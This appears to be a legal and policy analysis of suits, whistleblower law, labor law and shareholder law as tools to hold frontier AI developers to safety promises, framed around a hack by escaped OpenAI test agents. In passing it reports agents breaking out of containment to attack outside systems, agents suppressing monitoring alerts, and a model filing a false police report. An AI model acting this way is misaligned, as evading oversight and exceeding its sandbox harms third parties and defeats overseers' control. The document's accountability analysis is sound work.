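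OpenAI's best legal argument is probably that these were statements about research and public policy, which the First Amendment protects more fully than advertising. Nike made a similar argument in California. In the 1990s it defended the conditions in its suppliers' Asian factories in press releases and letters to universities. An activist named Marc Kasky sued under the UCL, alleging that the statements were false, and Nike replied that it was taking part in a public debate. In 2002 the California Supreme Court held that a seller making factual claims about its own operations, to an audience that includes potential customers, is engaged in commercial speech, which the state may punish if it is false. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but then dismissed it without deciding it, and the parties settled.

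A later case helps with materiality. The lock maker Kwikset had labeled products "Made in U.S.A." when they contained foreign parts. In 2011 the same court accepted that buyers may care how and where a company makes a lock even if it works well. So a California judge has good authority for applying consumer law to OpenAI's statements about how it tests its models. OpenAI would say that nobody has bought its unreleased models. The state can answer that the same company makes the models people do buy, using the same safety practices.

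Against a developer that had said nothing about containment, a prosecutor would need one of the other theories.

A claim under the unlawful prong depends on a violation of another law, and the federal computer fraud statute is one candidate. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done what the agents did, it would likely be a crime under that statute. But hacking statutes generally require that a person acted knowingly or intentionally, and OpenAI will say that no one at the company did.

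Under the unfair prong, Bonta would argue that running hacking agents in a leaky environment does more harm than good, and that people whose computers are at risk can't protect themselves from a test they don't know about. OpenAI would answer that it runs these tests to find out which models are dangerous before it releases them, that the federal government bases its own framework on similar tests, and that companies may test less if courts make testing legally risky. That would be a good reply to the 15 states that demanded a halt to such tests, but a weaker one to Bonta, who can accept the tests and object to how the agents are contained.

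To prove nuisance, the state has to show a continuing danger to many people, and a single attack that ended in July wouldn't be enough. Bonta therefore cites later discoveries. OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Some of the best evidence against OpenAI therefore comes from its own recent disclosures. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. That last point would be a poor defense, because a nuisance is still unlawful when other companies create one too,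 but it might persuade a judge that the remedy belongs to a legislature.

OpenAI might also argue that SB 53 settles the matter, since the legislature decided which incidents count and left this one out. California courts block UCL claims against conduct the legislature has clearly permitted. But they have held since 1999 that failing to forbid something doesn't amount to permitting it, and SB 53 excludes this incident only from a duty to report.

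### The suit to stop development altogether

The states accuse OpenAI of telling the public that its work was safer than it was, whereas the nonprofits argue that AI companies' own warnings are correct. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the nonprofits quote Altman, Amodei, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg on the dangers of AI, along with a risk disclosure from Anthropic's filing to go public, and comment: "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." The firm's founder, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general until January 2026, when the state was preparing to try its case against Meta.

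The plaintiffs believe the warnings, so they can't easily claim that the warnings deceived anyone. They need the UCL's unfair or unlawful prong instead. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's use of their computers. These allegations closely follow the Civil Code's definition of a nuisance, which suggests that nuisance is the unlawful act on which the plaintiffs want to base their UCL claim.

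The plaintiffs also cite incidents beyond OpenAI's attack, including unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report that an Anthropic model made to the Philadelphia police. The incidents show that more than one company has lost control of agents, but the evidence is stronger against some defendants than others, and each company will insist that the plaintiffs prove their case against it separately. The harms are also modest compared with a halt to all new models, so the plaintiffs must persuade the court that these incidents are early signs of a much larger danger. Their best evidence for that is the companies' own statements.

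California courts can also decline to hear a UCL claim that would require them to make complex economic policy, on the ground that legislators and agencies are better placed to do it. A request to freeze most of the American AI industry seems as clear a candidate as any. The plaintiffs can answer that no legislature or agency is making that policy. Judges have sometimes been moved by that argument in environmental cases, but I would be surprised if a trial judge granted the whole request.

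A smaller win is more realistic. If the judge finds that at least one of the four groups has standing and lets part of the case continue, the plaintiffs could demand documents from all five companies, including four that no attorney general has yet sued over testing. The companies' first formal responses weren't due until at least mid-December.

### What such suits yield

The Meta settlement of August 2026 is the best guide to a successful outcome. Twenty-nine states sued Meta in 2023 over features that they said addicted children, and the first trial, involving four of the states, began on August 18. Meta settled during the trial's second week. The judge approved the deal the same day, Law360 reported.

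Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026), though news reports put the total at $18 billion. Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion, so even the maximum would average less than 1 percent of that per year. Florida's attorney general refused to join and called the payments "peanuts".

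The changes to the product may matter more. Children get a combined two-hour daily limit on Instagram and Facebook, which only a parent can lift, and mandatory pauses during long sessions. The limits last five years, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta*. An independent auditor will assess how well Meta carries out the measures.

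The states receive about 30 percent of the settlement money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar features and together pay the same amount, according to Free Speech Center's *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (2026). This is a clever answer to the complaint that a lawsuit binds only one company, because it gives every state a financial reason to pursue the other two. It also saves Meta about $5 billion if the states fail. Neither Google nor TikTok had commented when the deal was announced.

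The states got this far by relying heavily on Meta's internal research, obtained through discovery, which showed that the company understood the risks to minors, according to EPIC. Meta also had to consider its recent loss in New Mexico's separate case, where a jury set penalties of $375 million at the state's maximum of $5,000 per violation, as reported in TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. That works out to 75,000 violations. A court later added $567 million to address children's mental health online, a type of payment available under nuisance law.

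The choice of legal theory also affects how much money is at stake in California's case. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a judge counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 of them would cost OpenAI about $400,000, a trivial sum for a company that investors value at more than $850 billion. If the judge counted each Californian whom a misleading statement reached, the maximum would run into billions. Claims about testing itself can therefore produce an injunction, but the threat of a large penalty comes from deception claims. I suspect this is one reason prosecutors keep pleading both.

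The order would be harder to write than Meta's, since anyone can check whether an app locks a teenager out after two hours. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical testing company, to maintain a reasonable data security program, because the order didn't tell the company what to do or stop doing. An order to develop AI safely would have the same defect. An order would be specific enough to enforce if it required live human monitoring of every hacking test, an outside check of the test environment, and a report to the state within days of any escape. A court could probably order some of that after a trial, and OpenAI could agree to all of it in a settlement.

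A child-safety deal modeled on Meta's would contain nothing like this, so it would give the eight states no new authority over testing.

### The ruling that would settle it

OpenAI's first move in San Francisco will probably be a demurrer, a motion arguing that the state would have no case even if every allegation were true. The main thing to watch is whether the unfairness and nuisance claims survive. For that, the judge would have to accept that testing a model nobody can buy is a business practice, and that harm to people who aren't customers counts. Both seem likely enough to me in California, where courts have applied the UCL to matters as internal as unpaid overtime, although a labor statute supplied the violation in that case.

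A trial judge's ruling binds only the parties. A published opinion from California's Court of Appeal would bind every trial court in the state, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters, and judges in other states would probably pay attention to it. An appeal at this early stage is possible but uncommon, and the Meta case took nearly three years to reach trial. Companies facing a bad precedent also have a strong reason to settle first. If Bonta settles with OpenAI before an appeals court rules, OpenAI will be under an order for some years, but the next developer could still argue that an attorney general has no authority over its tests.

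## Can labor and employment law open AI companies to scrutiny?

Bonta's case against OpenAI depends partly on records that he says the company has refused to hand over. Some OpenAI employees have presumably seen them, and labor and employment law affects whether those employees can safely talk. It restricts the agreements a company can use to keep staff quiet, and it protects some employees from retaliation when they report a danger and most employees when they protest together about working conditions. These laws don't require a company to build AI carefully, so their value for oversight depends on whether an official hears from an insider and then acts.

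### The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to promise never to disparage it. He refused, which put at risk nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After embarrassing press coverage that May, OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

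In June one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets. The SEC has no authority over AI safety, but its Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to it, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The whistleblowers' lawyer said that OpenAI's agreements barred staff from reporting such violations to the SEC and made them give up the awards the SEC pays for tips, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024). In large cases the awards are 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects, a serious incentive even for a well-paid engineer.

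To prove a violation, the SEC doesn't have to show that the company ever enforced the agreement or that anyone stayed silent because of it. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 over exit agreements that made staff waive whistleblower awards. Whistleblower Network News reported that OpenAI's agreements may also have broken the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which lets people reveal trade secrets to officials in confidence when they report suspected lawbreaking. That immunity matters at an AI company because much of what an insider could report is a trade secret.

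The response was modest. Another of the whistleblowers' lawyers told the Washington Post that the SEC had replied, but the newspaper couldn't establish whether it had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). The SEC doesn't seem to have announced a case since. On August 1, 2024, Iowa senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stifling disclosures to regulators. Other senators, in a letter published by Sen. Brian Schatz's office (2024), cited press reports about the whistleblowers and asked whether OpenAI would keep its promise to spend 20 percent of its computing power on safety research. OpenAI didn't have to answer either letter. The biggest change was the end of the old terms, which came before anyone had filed a complaint.

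Rule 21F-17 protects only conversations with the SEC about securities law. An engineer who thinks a model could help someone make a pathogen has nothing to report under it unless the company has told investors otherwise.

### Who can report a danger, and to whom

Most state whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. They suit AI poorly because much of what worries insiders is legal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this point in an open letter asking for a "right to warn". Legislators have since tried to extend protection to people who raise such concerns.

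| | California's SB 53 | Connecticut's 2026 act | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees with similar duties | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; a breach of SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | A violation of federal law connected with AI; a substantial and specific danger to which the company hasn't responded properly |
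| To whom | The attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to act | Not specified | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or someone inside the company with power to act |
| Remedy | The employee can sue, with legal fees and fast court orders | The attorney general can sue for up to $1,000 per violation and a court order | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
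| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force since October 2026 | A bill |

California's remedy is the best developed. *California § 1107.1* (Counsel Stack, 2025) requires an employee who sues to show only that the report contributed to the employer's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider how the retaliation would deter colleagues. The order stays in force during any appeal.

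Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem, and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter. The October 2025 memorandum requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety questions, and the quarterly reports would help Bonta establish which dangers they knew about.

The whistleblower protections in SB 53 are weakest in their definitions. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear who counts as "responsible" for safety incidents. The term could cover everyone in information security or only part of the safety team. A danger to 49 people falls below the catastrophic threshold, as do larger harms spread over several incidents. The maximum state fine for retaliation is $10,000, compared with $1 million for violating the rest of SB 53. Nothing stops a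 company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that such late amendments narrowed protections that critics of the industry had wanted.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer noticed in June 2026 that hacking agents could get out of their test environment. To report the danger itself under SB 53, the engineer would need to be a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the flaw could lead to a catastrophe as the law defines one. If OpenAI's published safety framework promised containment, it would be safer to report the flaw as a breach of that framework, because SB 53 makes such breaches unlawful and any employee can report unlawful conduct. A colleague in New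 York would have an easier time, because the state's general whistleblower law covers substantial dangers to public health or safety, and LawAI notes that harm to a single person can be enough.

Connecticut's law looks similar to California's but protects employees less. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) mostly concerns chatbots and subscriptions, and it enforces those parts through the state's unfair trade practices law. The section on frontier developers has its own small penalty, which only the attorney general can collect. Employees would have to sue under the state's older whistleblower statute, which covers reports of lawbreaking. Read literally, the new section also bars only a rule, policy or contract that permits retaliation, so a manager who fired someone without any such policy might not break it. California's definition of catastrophic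 risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, but Connecticut's requires that the model help make a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

The federal bill has the broadest coverage. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and 22 groups endorsed it in a letter that his office publicized. It would override nondisclosure agreements for protected reports and stop companies from forcing retaliation claims into private arbitration. The AI Whistleblower Initiative supports insiders and wants the bill passed, but its analysis, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), objects that the employee would have to prove the company "failed to appropriately respond" to the danger. The company could point to any gesture as a response. The bill also doesn't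 protect people who report breaches of state AI laws, which currently include the country's only frontier safety statutes.

LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, last updated in June 2026, shows no action on the bill since its referral to a Senate committee. That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The proposal had not become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in late August.

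At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that talking to METR was his job. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email and reported it within minutes. Balesni, who had been negotiating a commitment among companies to keep AI reasoning readable by humans, said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety groups. Wang's and Balesni's accounts come from Koch (2026), *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an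 opinion piece written with two other advocates for whistleblowers.

Outsiders can't yet tell which version is right. But even on Korbak's account, SB 53 would probably not protect what he told METR, which is neither a government body nor his superior. The federal bill has the same gap. It also doesn't clearly protect METR's own staff, because they work for METR, not the developer. Under the White House accord, companies are supposed to rely on outside auditors, and an auditor will learn less if employees think they could be fired for being candid.

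### Would a protest about model safety count?

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. An employer that fires someone for this usually has to offer them their job back and make up their lost pay, but it pays no fine. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the law, couldn't decide cases for most of 2025 because President Trump had dismissed a member and left it short of a quorum.

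The protest must concern the employees' interests as employees, a limit that matters for AI. In 1962 the Supreme Court protected seven machinists who walked out of a freezing workshop. In 2004 the Board refused to protect nurses who had called a state hotline about dangerous heat in a nursing home, on the ground that they were worried about the patients rather than their own conditions. Criticizing the employer's product is riskier still. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the firing of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programs without mentioning their pay dispute.

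A petition in which OpenAI engineers said only that the next model might escape control would closely resemble the nurses' call. The danger would threaten the engineers too, but as members of the public rather than as employees. Their case would be much stronger if they wrote that too few people were monitoring the agents at night, that they feared prosecution for hacking done by their tests, or that colleagues had lost their jobs for raising concerns. Employees who care mainly about catastrophe would therefore need to present their concern at least partly as a problem with their working conditions.

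The act also excludes supervisors, who use their own judgment to hire, discipline or direct others, and independent contractors. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who make company policy. An AI company could argue that a senior researcher who leads a team, or a safety specialist who drafts the rules for releasing models, belongs in one of these groups. Balesni's work with OpenAI's executives and board on an industry commitment is the kind of activity that would prompt this argument.

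A dispute at Google nearly led to a ruling on whether objecting to what a customer does with technology is a labor protest. In 2019 Google fired several employees who had campaigned against its work for the US border agency. Labor officials at first declined to challenge the firings over that campaign, then changed their minds in 2021 under a new acting general counsel. Google settled in 2022, so neither the Board nor a court decided the question.

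### What unions have won on AI

Unions have had much more success protecting jobs and pay from AI. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract, which followed a 148-day strike, prevents studios from requiring writers to use AI and from treating its output as a writer's work. Studios must also tell writers when material they give them came from AI. SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, won rules on consent and payment for digital replicas the same year, and its July 2025 video game contract also lets performers suspend their consent during a strike. Both unions' film and television contracts came up for renewal in 2026. Las Vegas hotel workers won up to six months' notice of new technology and severance pay if it eliminates their jobs. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts won a ban on fully automated equipment.

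Arbitrators can enforce such clauses without waiting for a court. In late 2025, an arbitrator found that Politico had broken its journalists' contract by introducing AI features without the notice and human oversight the contract required. Few public regulators have a comparable ruling on AI yet.

But these contracts bind companies that use AI, and they contain almost nothing about how anyone builds it. The writers came closest by reserving the right to argue that studios may not train models on their scripts, but their contract didn't settle the question. Microsoft is unusual because it both develops frontier models and bargains with unions. Game testers at its ZeniMax subsidiary won the right to be notified of AI systems that could affect their work, and in 2023 Microsoft promised the AFL-CIO that it would listen to workers when developing AI. The promise lets unions comment on Microsoft's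 systems but not block them.

The law would also limit what a union of AI researchers could force a company to negotiate. Employers must bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, but the Supreme Court has exempted many decisions at the core of running a business. Decisions to train or release a model are probably exempt. The union could still bargain over how many people monitor tests and whether researchers can refuse to run unsafe ones.

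A union contract's just-cause clause might do more for safety than any of these. Most American employees work "at will", so a company can fire them for almost any reason. Union contracts usually require just cause for firing and let an arbitrator review the evidence. Under such a contract, OpenAI would have had to prove to an arbitrator that its three researchers mishandled information, instead of posting a statement on X.

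As far as is publicly known, no American frontier developer bargains with a union of its researchers. The closest attempt has been in London, where the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 Google DeepMind employees wanted to join the Communication Workers Union, largely over the company's military contracts. British labor law would govern that effort. Some of the contractors who rate answers for Google's Gemini models have also tried to organize. Their employer, GlobalLogic, laid off more than 200 people in 2025, and some of the workers said the layoffs were retaliation.

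AI staff have had more success with petitions. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, which analyzed drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons. The employees did not need the NLRB because Google could not easily replace them. But Google dropped the pledge in February 2025, and the employees had no contract that let them enforce it. A year later several hundred Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Both campaigns concerned how customers use AI, and so far no comparable campaign has stopped a training run.

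### When an employee's disclosure has moved an official

The clearest example comes from social media. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave the SEC, Congress and the press internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers. That November a bipartisan group of attorneys general announced an investigation, which led to the 2023 lawsuits and eventually to Meta's settlement in August 2026. Many of the attorneys general had already been pressing Facebook about children, but Haugen told them what evidence existed. They used consumer law to reach the settlement, and the SEC has not announced any case based on her complaints.

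The most influential disclosure about AI has been a resignation. Jacob Coxon, who did pre-training research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, quit Anthropic in September 2026 and published a letter on X. It drew more than 100 million views and brought three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same legislation, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the speaker of the New York City Council asked him to testify while the council considered a package of AI bills. Whistleblower law had little to do with this. Coxon had already left, and neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects disclosures to the public.

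In a letter to the Senate that September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason for binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). They said whistleblower protections and other measures deserved attention, but left them out of their minimum demands.

Fortune reported that several former OpenAI employees also signed both an open letter and a court brief against the company's plan to end nonprofit control. The attorneys general later won concessions, but it is hard to separate the employees' influence from that of the other campaigners and of Musk. Bonta's November complaint quotes current and former staff, which shows that their words were useful as evidence, though not that they started the case. He opened his investigation after the Hugging Face attack (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity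 incident notices*). In February 2026, the Midas Project, an outside watchdog, made the first prominent complaint that OpenAI had violated SB 53 (Fortune, 2026).

State officials want AI workers to report problems. The 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August told it not to retaliate against staff who did so. In September New York's attorney general, Letitia James, invited AI workers to anonymously report unsafe or illegal practices, including possible computer crimes and breaches of the state's data security law (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). An anonymous tip may protect an engineer better than a right to sue after being fired, but it is harder for officials to follow up if the engineer never answers their questions.

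The public record may understate what insiders have done, because good tips often stay secret. The best evidence that this route matters would be a case that an attorney general opened because an employee revealed an incident the company had hidden. A court order reinstating a fired researcher under SB 53 would show that the law's protection is real, and directors delaying a model after an anonymous report would show that the internal channel works. Some of the missing data will come from SB 53, which requires California's attorney general to publish an anonymized yearly summary of covered employees' reports starting January 1, 2027.

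## Can shareholders and securities law hold AI companies to safety promises?

An engineer can take a safety problem to the SEC only if the company has told investors something different. More AI developers now have public investors to inform, since SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, went public in June 2026 and Anthropic followed in November. Of the six companies that signed the White House accord, only OpenAI is still private. Shareholders can sue directors for breaking their duties and companies for misleading investors, but no court seems to have decided either kind of suit over the safety of a frontier model.

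### What a public benefit corporation owes, and to whom

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law. Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC to name at least one public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public, describes the company's public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit.

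Section 365(a) requires the directors to balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider outsiders' interests only where doing so also serves shareholders, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explains. For a frontier developer, the people materially affected could include anyone whose computer an escaped AI agent might attack.

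Those people can't enforce the duty, however, because under section 365(b) a director owes no duty to outsiders based on their interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for the damage its agents did, but not for failing to balance shareholders' interests with those of the people it affects. Only shareholders can bring that claim, so the public depends on them to object when a company gives their own interests too much weight.

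At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement that can help them judge the balance. It must include the company's public benefit objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, and factual information about how well it has done. The company doesn't have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it, but a listed company with many thousands of shareholders could hardly keep it private.

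### Two percent, or two million dollars

In an ordinary Delaware company, the owner of a single share can bring a derivative suit, which is a suit against directors on the company's behalf. Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials, notes that Delaware set a minimum holding for PBCs. Under section 367, the people suing over the balance must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

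Stan put OpenAI's value at $852 billion when the company filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

| | OpenAI while private | OpenAI if listed at the same value | Anthropic at its offering price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the shares | $17.04 billion | $17.04 billion | $30 billion |
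| Dollar alternative | None | $2 million | $2 million |
| Holding needed to sue | $17.04 billion | $2 million | $2 million, or 24,097 shares |
| Fraction of the company | 1 in 50 | 1 in 426,000 | 1 in 750,000 |

Going public would therefore cut the shareholding needed to sue OpenAI's directors by a factor of about 8,500. While OpenAI is private, only the foundation, a few huge investors such as Microsoft and SoftBank, or a very large group of employees acting together could meet the threshold. The big investors also do business with OpenAI, and most of the foundation's directors are also directors of the company, so they would be suing themselves.

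OpenAI has no firm date for going public. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it would happen in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September, Altman said the company wouldn't rush (Estrada 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

For a large pension fund, $2 million is a small holding, and a few hundred individuals could pool that much. But Delaware generally requires people who bring a derivative suit to have owned their shares at the time of the decision they are challenging. So anyone who first bought Anthropic stock in the public offering can't use such a suit to challenge a model the company released in the summer of 2026.

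### Why such a suit would probably fail

In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook, issued the first written decision on what a PBC's directors owe shareholders when control of the company changes hands. MPower Financing, which lends to international students, had nearly run out of cash. Two of its lenders offered a rescue loan in exchange for the right to convert their debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the 2021 funding round. Converting would have raised the lenders' stake from about 25 to about 85 percent. Other shareholders sued, saying the directors had not looked hard enough for a better deal.

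Directors selling control of an ordinary company must normally seek the best price reasonably available. Cook held that this rule can't bind the directors of a PBC, because they have to balance price against other interests. He then dismissed the case under the safe harbor in section 365(b), which protects a director whose balancing decision was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The shareholders had to allege facts that took the decision outside the safe harbor, and they had already conceded that the directors on the committee were independent.

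Suppose shareholders with $2 million of Anthropic stock sued because its board approved the release of a model that the company's own testers thought was dangerous. They would struggle to show that no sensible person would have approved it. According to Akerman, another law firm, Cook treated this as a question of waste, which essentially requires that the company got nothing for what it gave up. A model released too early may still earn billions of dollars. The shareholders would also have trouble proving a conflict of interest, because under section 365(c) owning the company's stock does not by itself create one.

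Even if shareholders proved that the directors had failed to balance the required interests, the directors might not owe damages. Most Delaware companies have charter clauses that shield directors from damages, and section 365(c) prevents a court from treating a failure to balance as bad faith or disloyalty under those clauses unless the directors had a conflict of interest. The shareholders could still ask for an injunction, but they would need to sue before the release.

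OpenAI's rule that its directors consider only the mission on safety questions may be easier to enforce, because the 2 percent threshold and the safe harbor apply to balancing the mission against other interests, and directors aren't supposed to do that on safety. No court has ruled on this argument.

The MPower decision helps a board that wants to be careful. If Anthropic's directors refused a lucrative takeover because the buyer had a poor safety record, an investor could no longer argue that they had to take the best price. PBC law lets directors put safety ahead of money, but it gives shareholders very little power to make them do so. Directors can also lose that freedom, because since 2020 a PBC has been able to convert into a conventional company with the board's agreement and an ordinary shareholder vote.

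### Board minutes and the duty to monitor

Shareholders' best argument is that directors failed to meet the requirement to be informed. In the MPower case, the shareholders criticized only the search for other financing and never alleged that the directors had ignored borrowers or the company's public purpose. A safety suit would make that kind of claim, alleging that the board hadn't learned what the company's own testers found. To make it convincingly, the shareholders would need to know what the directors had read and discussed.

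Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets any shareholder, however small their stake, inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Shareholders need some evidence for their suspicion, but much less than they would need to win a case. Cook twice faulted the MPower shareholders for not using this right before they sued, and Cooley now expects experienced investors to demand records first. Delaware narrowed the right in March 2025, so shareholders can now usually get formal board materials, such as minutes and presentations, but not executives' emails.

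The same records can support a suit for breach of the duty to monitor, often called a Caremark claim after a 1996 decision. Directors breach this duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that keeps them informed of the company's central risks, or if they knowingly ignore the system's warnings. The 2 percent threshold doesn't apply, because it covers only suits over balancing. Directors of developers that aren't PBCs, such as Google, Meta and Microsoft, also have this duty.

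For two decades nearly all Caremark claims failed. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people. The board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety, and the case settled for $60 million. In 2021 a judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX, after two crashes that killed 346 people. The shareholders had used section 220 to obtain more than 630,000 pages of company records, which showed that the board had no committee for aircraft safety. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety. Under the 2025 amendments to section 220, shareholders would probably have obtained far fewer of those records.

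Shareholders lost the case closest to the Hugging Face attack. In 2020, Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates that SolarWinds, a software company, sent to thousands of customers. A Delaware judge dismissed the shareholders' suit against its directors in 2022. He accepted that the directors had paid too little attention to security, but found no sign of bad faith and noted that the company hadn't broken any law. Delaware judges have generally treated cybersecurity as a business risk, which directors may handle badly without breaching their duties.

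A safety statute such as SB 53 can strengthen shareholder suits even though its own penalties are small, because Delaware directors may not knowingly let their company break the law. If a board learned that testers were ignoring the safety framework that SB 53 requires the company to follow, and did nothing, shareholders could bring a much stronger case than those at SolarWinds had.

Shareholders would struggle to show that OpenAI's or Anthropic's directors had no monitoring system at all, since both companies have people and committees responsible for safety. A suit against OpenAI would depend on whether its directors had heard about the 80 losses of control that Bonta says the company admitted, and on how they responded. If nobody had told them, that would look more like negligence than bad faith, and negligence isn't enough to hold them liable.

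### Who controls Anthropic

Shareholders can vote instead of suing, but at Anthropic their votes count for little. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the rights attached to each class.

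| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One vote per share |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds a single share | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the directors whom the trust doesn't choose |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
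| N | Mostly business partners | None, except where the law requires it |

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in Anthropic and have expertise in subjects such as AI safety and national security. The trust's power has no end date, though Anthropic can amend it. The founders' control ends once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which they can do without losing any votes.

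Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thinks the founders will run Anthropic indefinitely. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he concludes that they could overrule the trust if the employees joined them, and that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Whether Anthropic keeps its safety promises therefore depends mostly on the seven founders and the trustees, and outside shareholders can't replace either group.

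The trust may also protect directors from lawsuits. Before shareholders can sue on the company's behalf, they usually have to show that the board couldn't judge impartially whether to bring the case itself. That will be difficult at a company where disinterested trustees appoint most of the directors.

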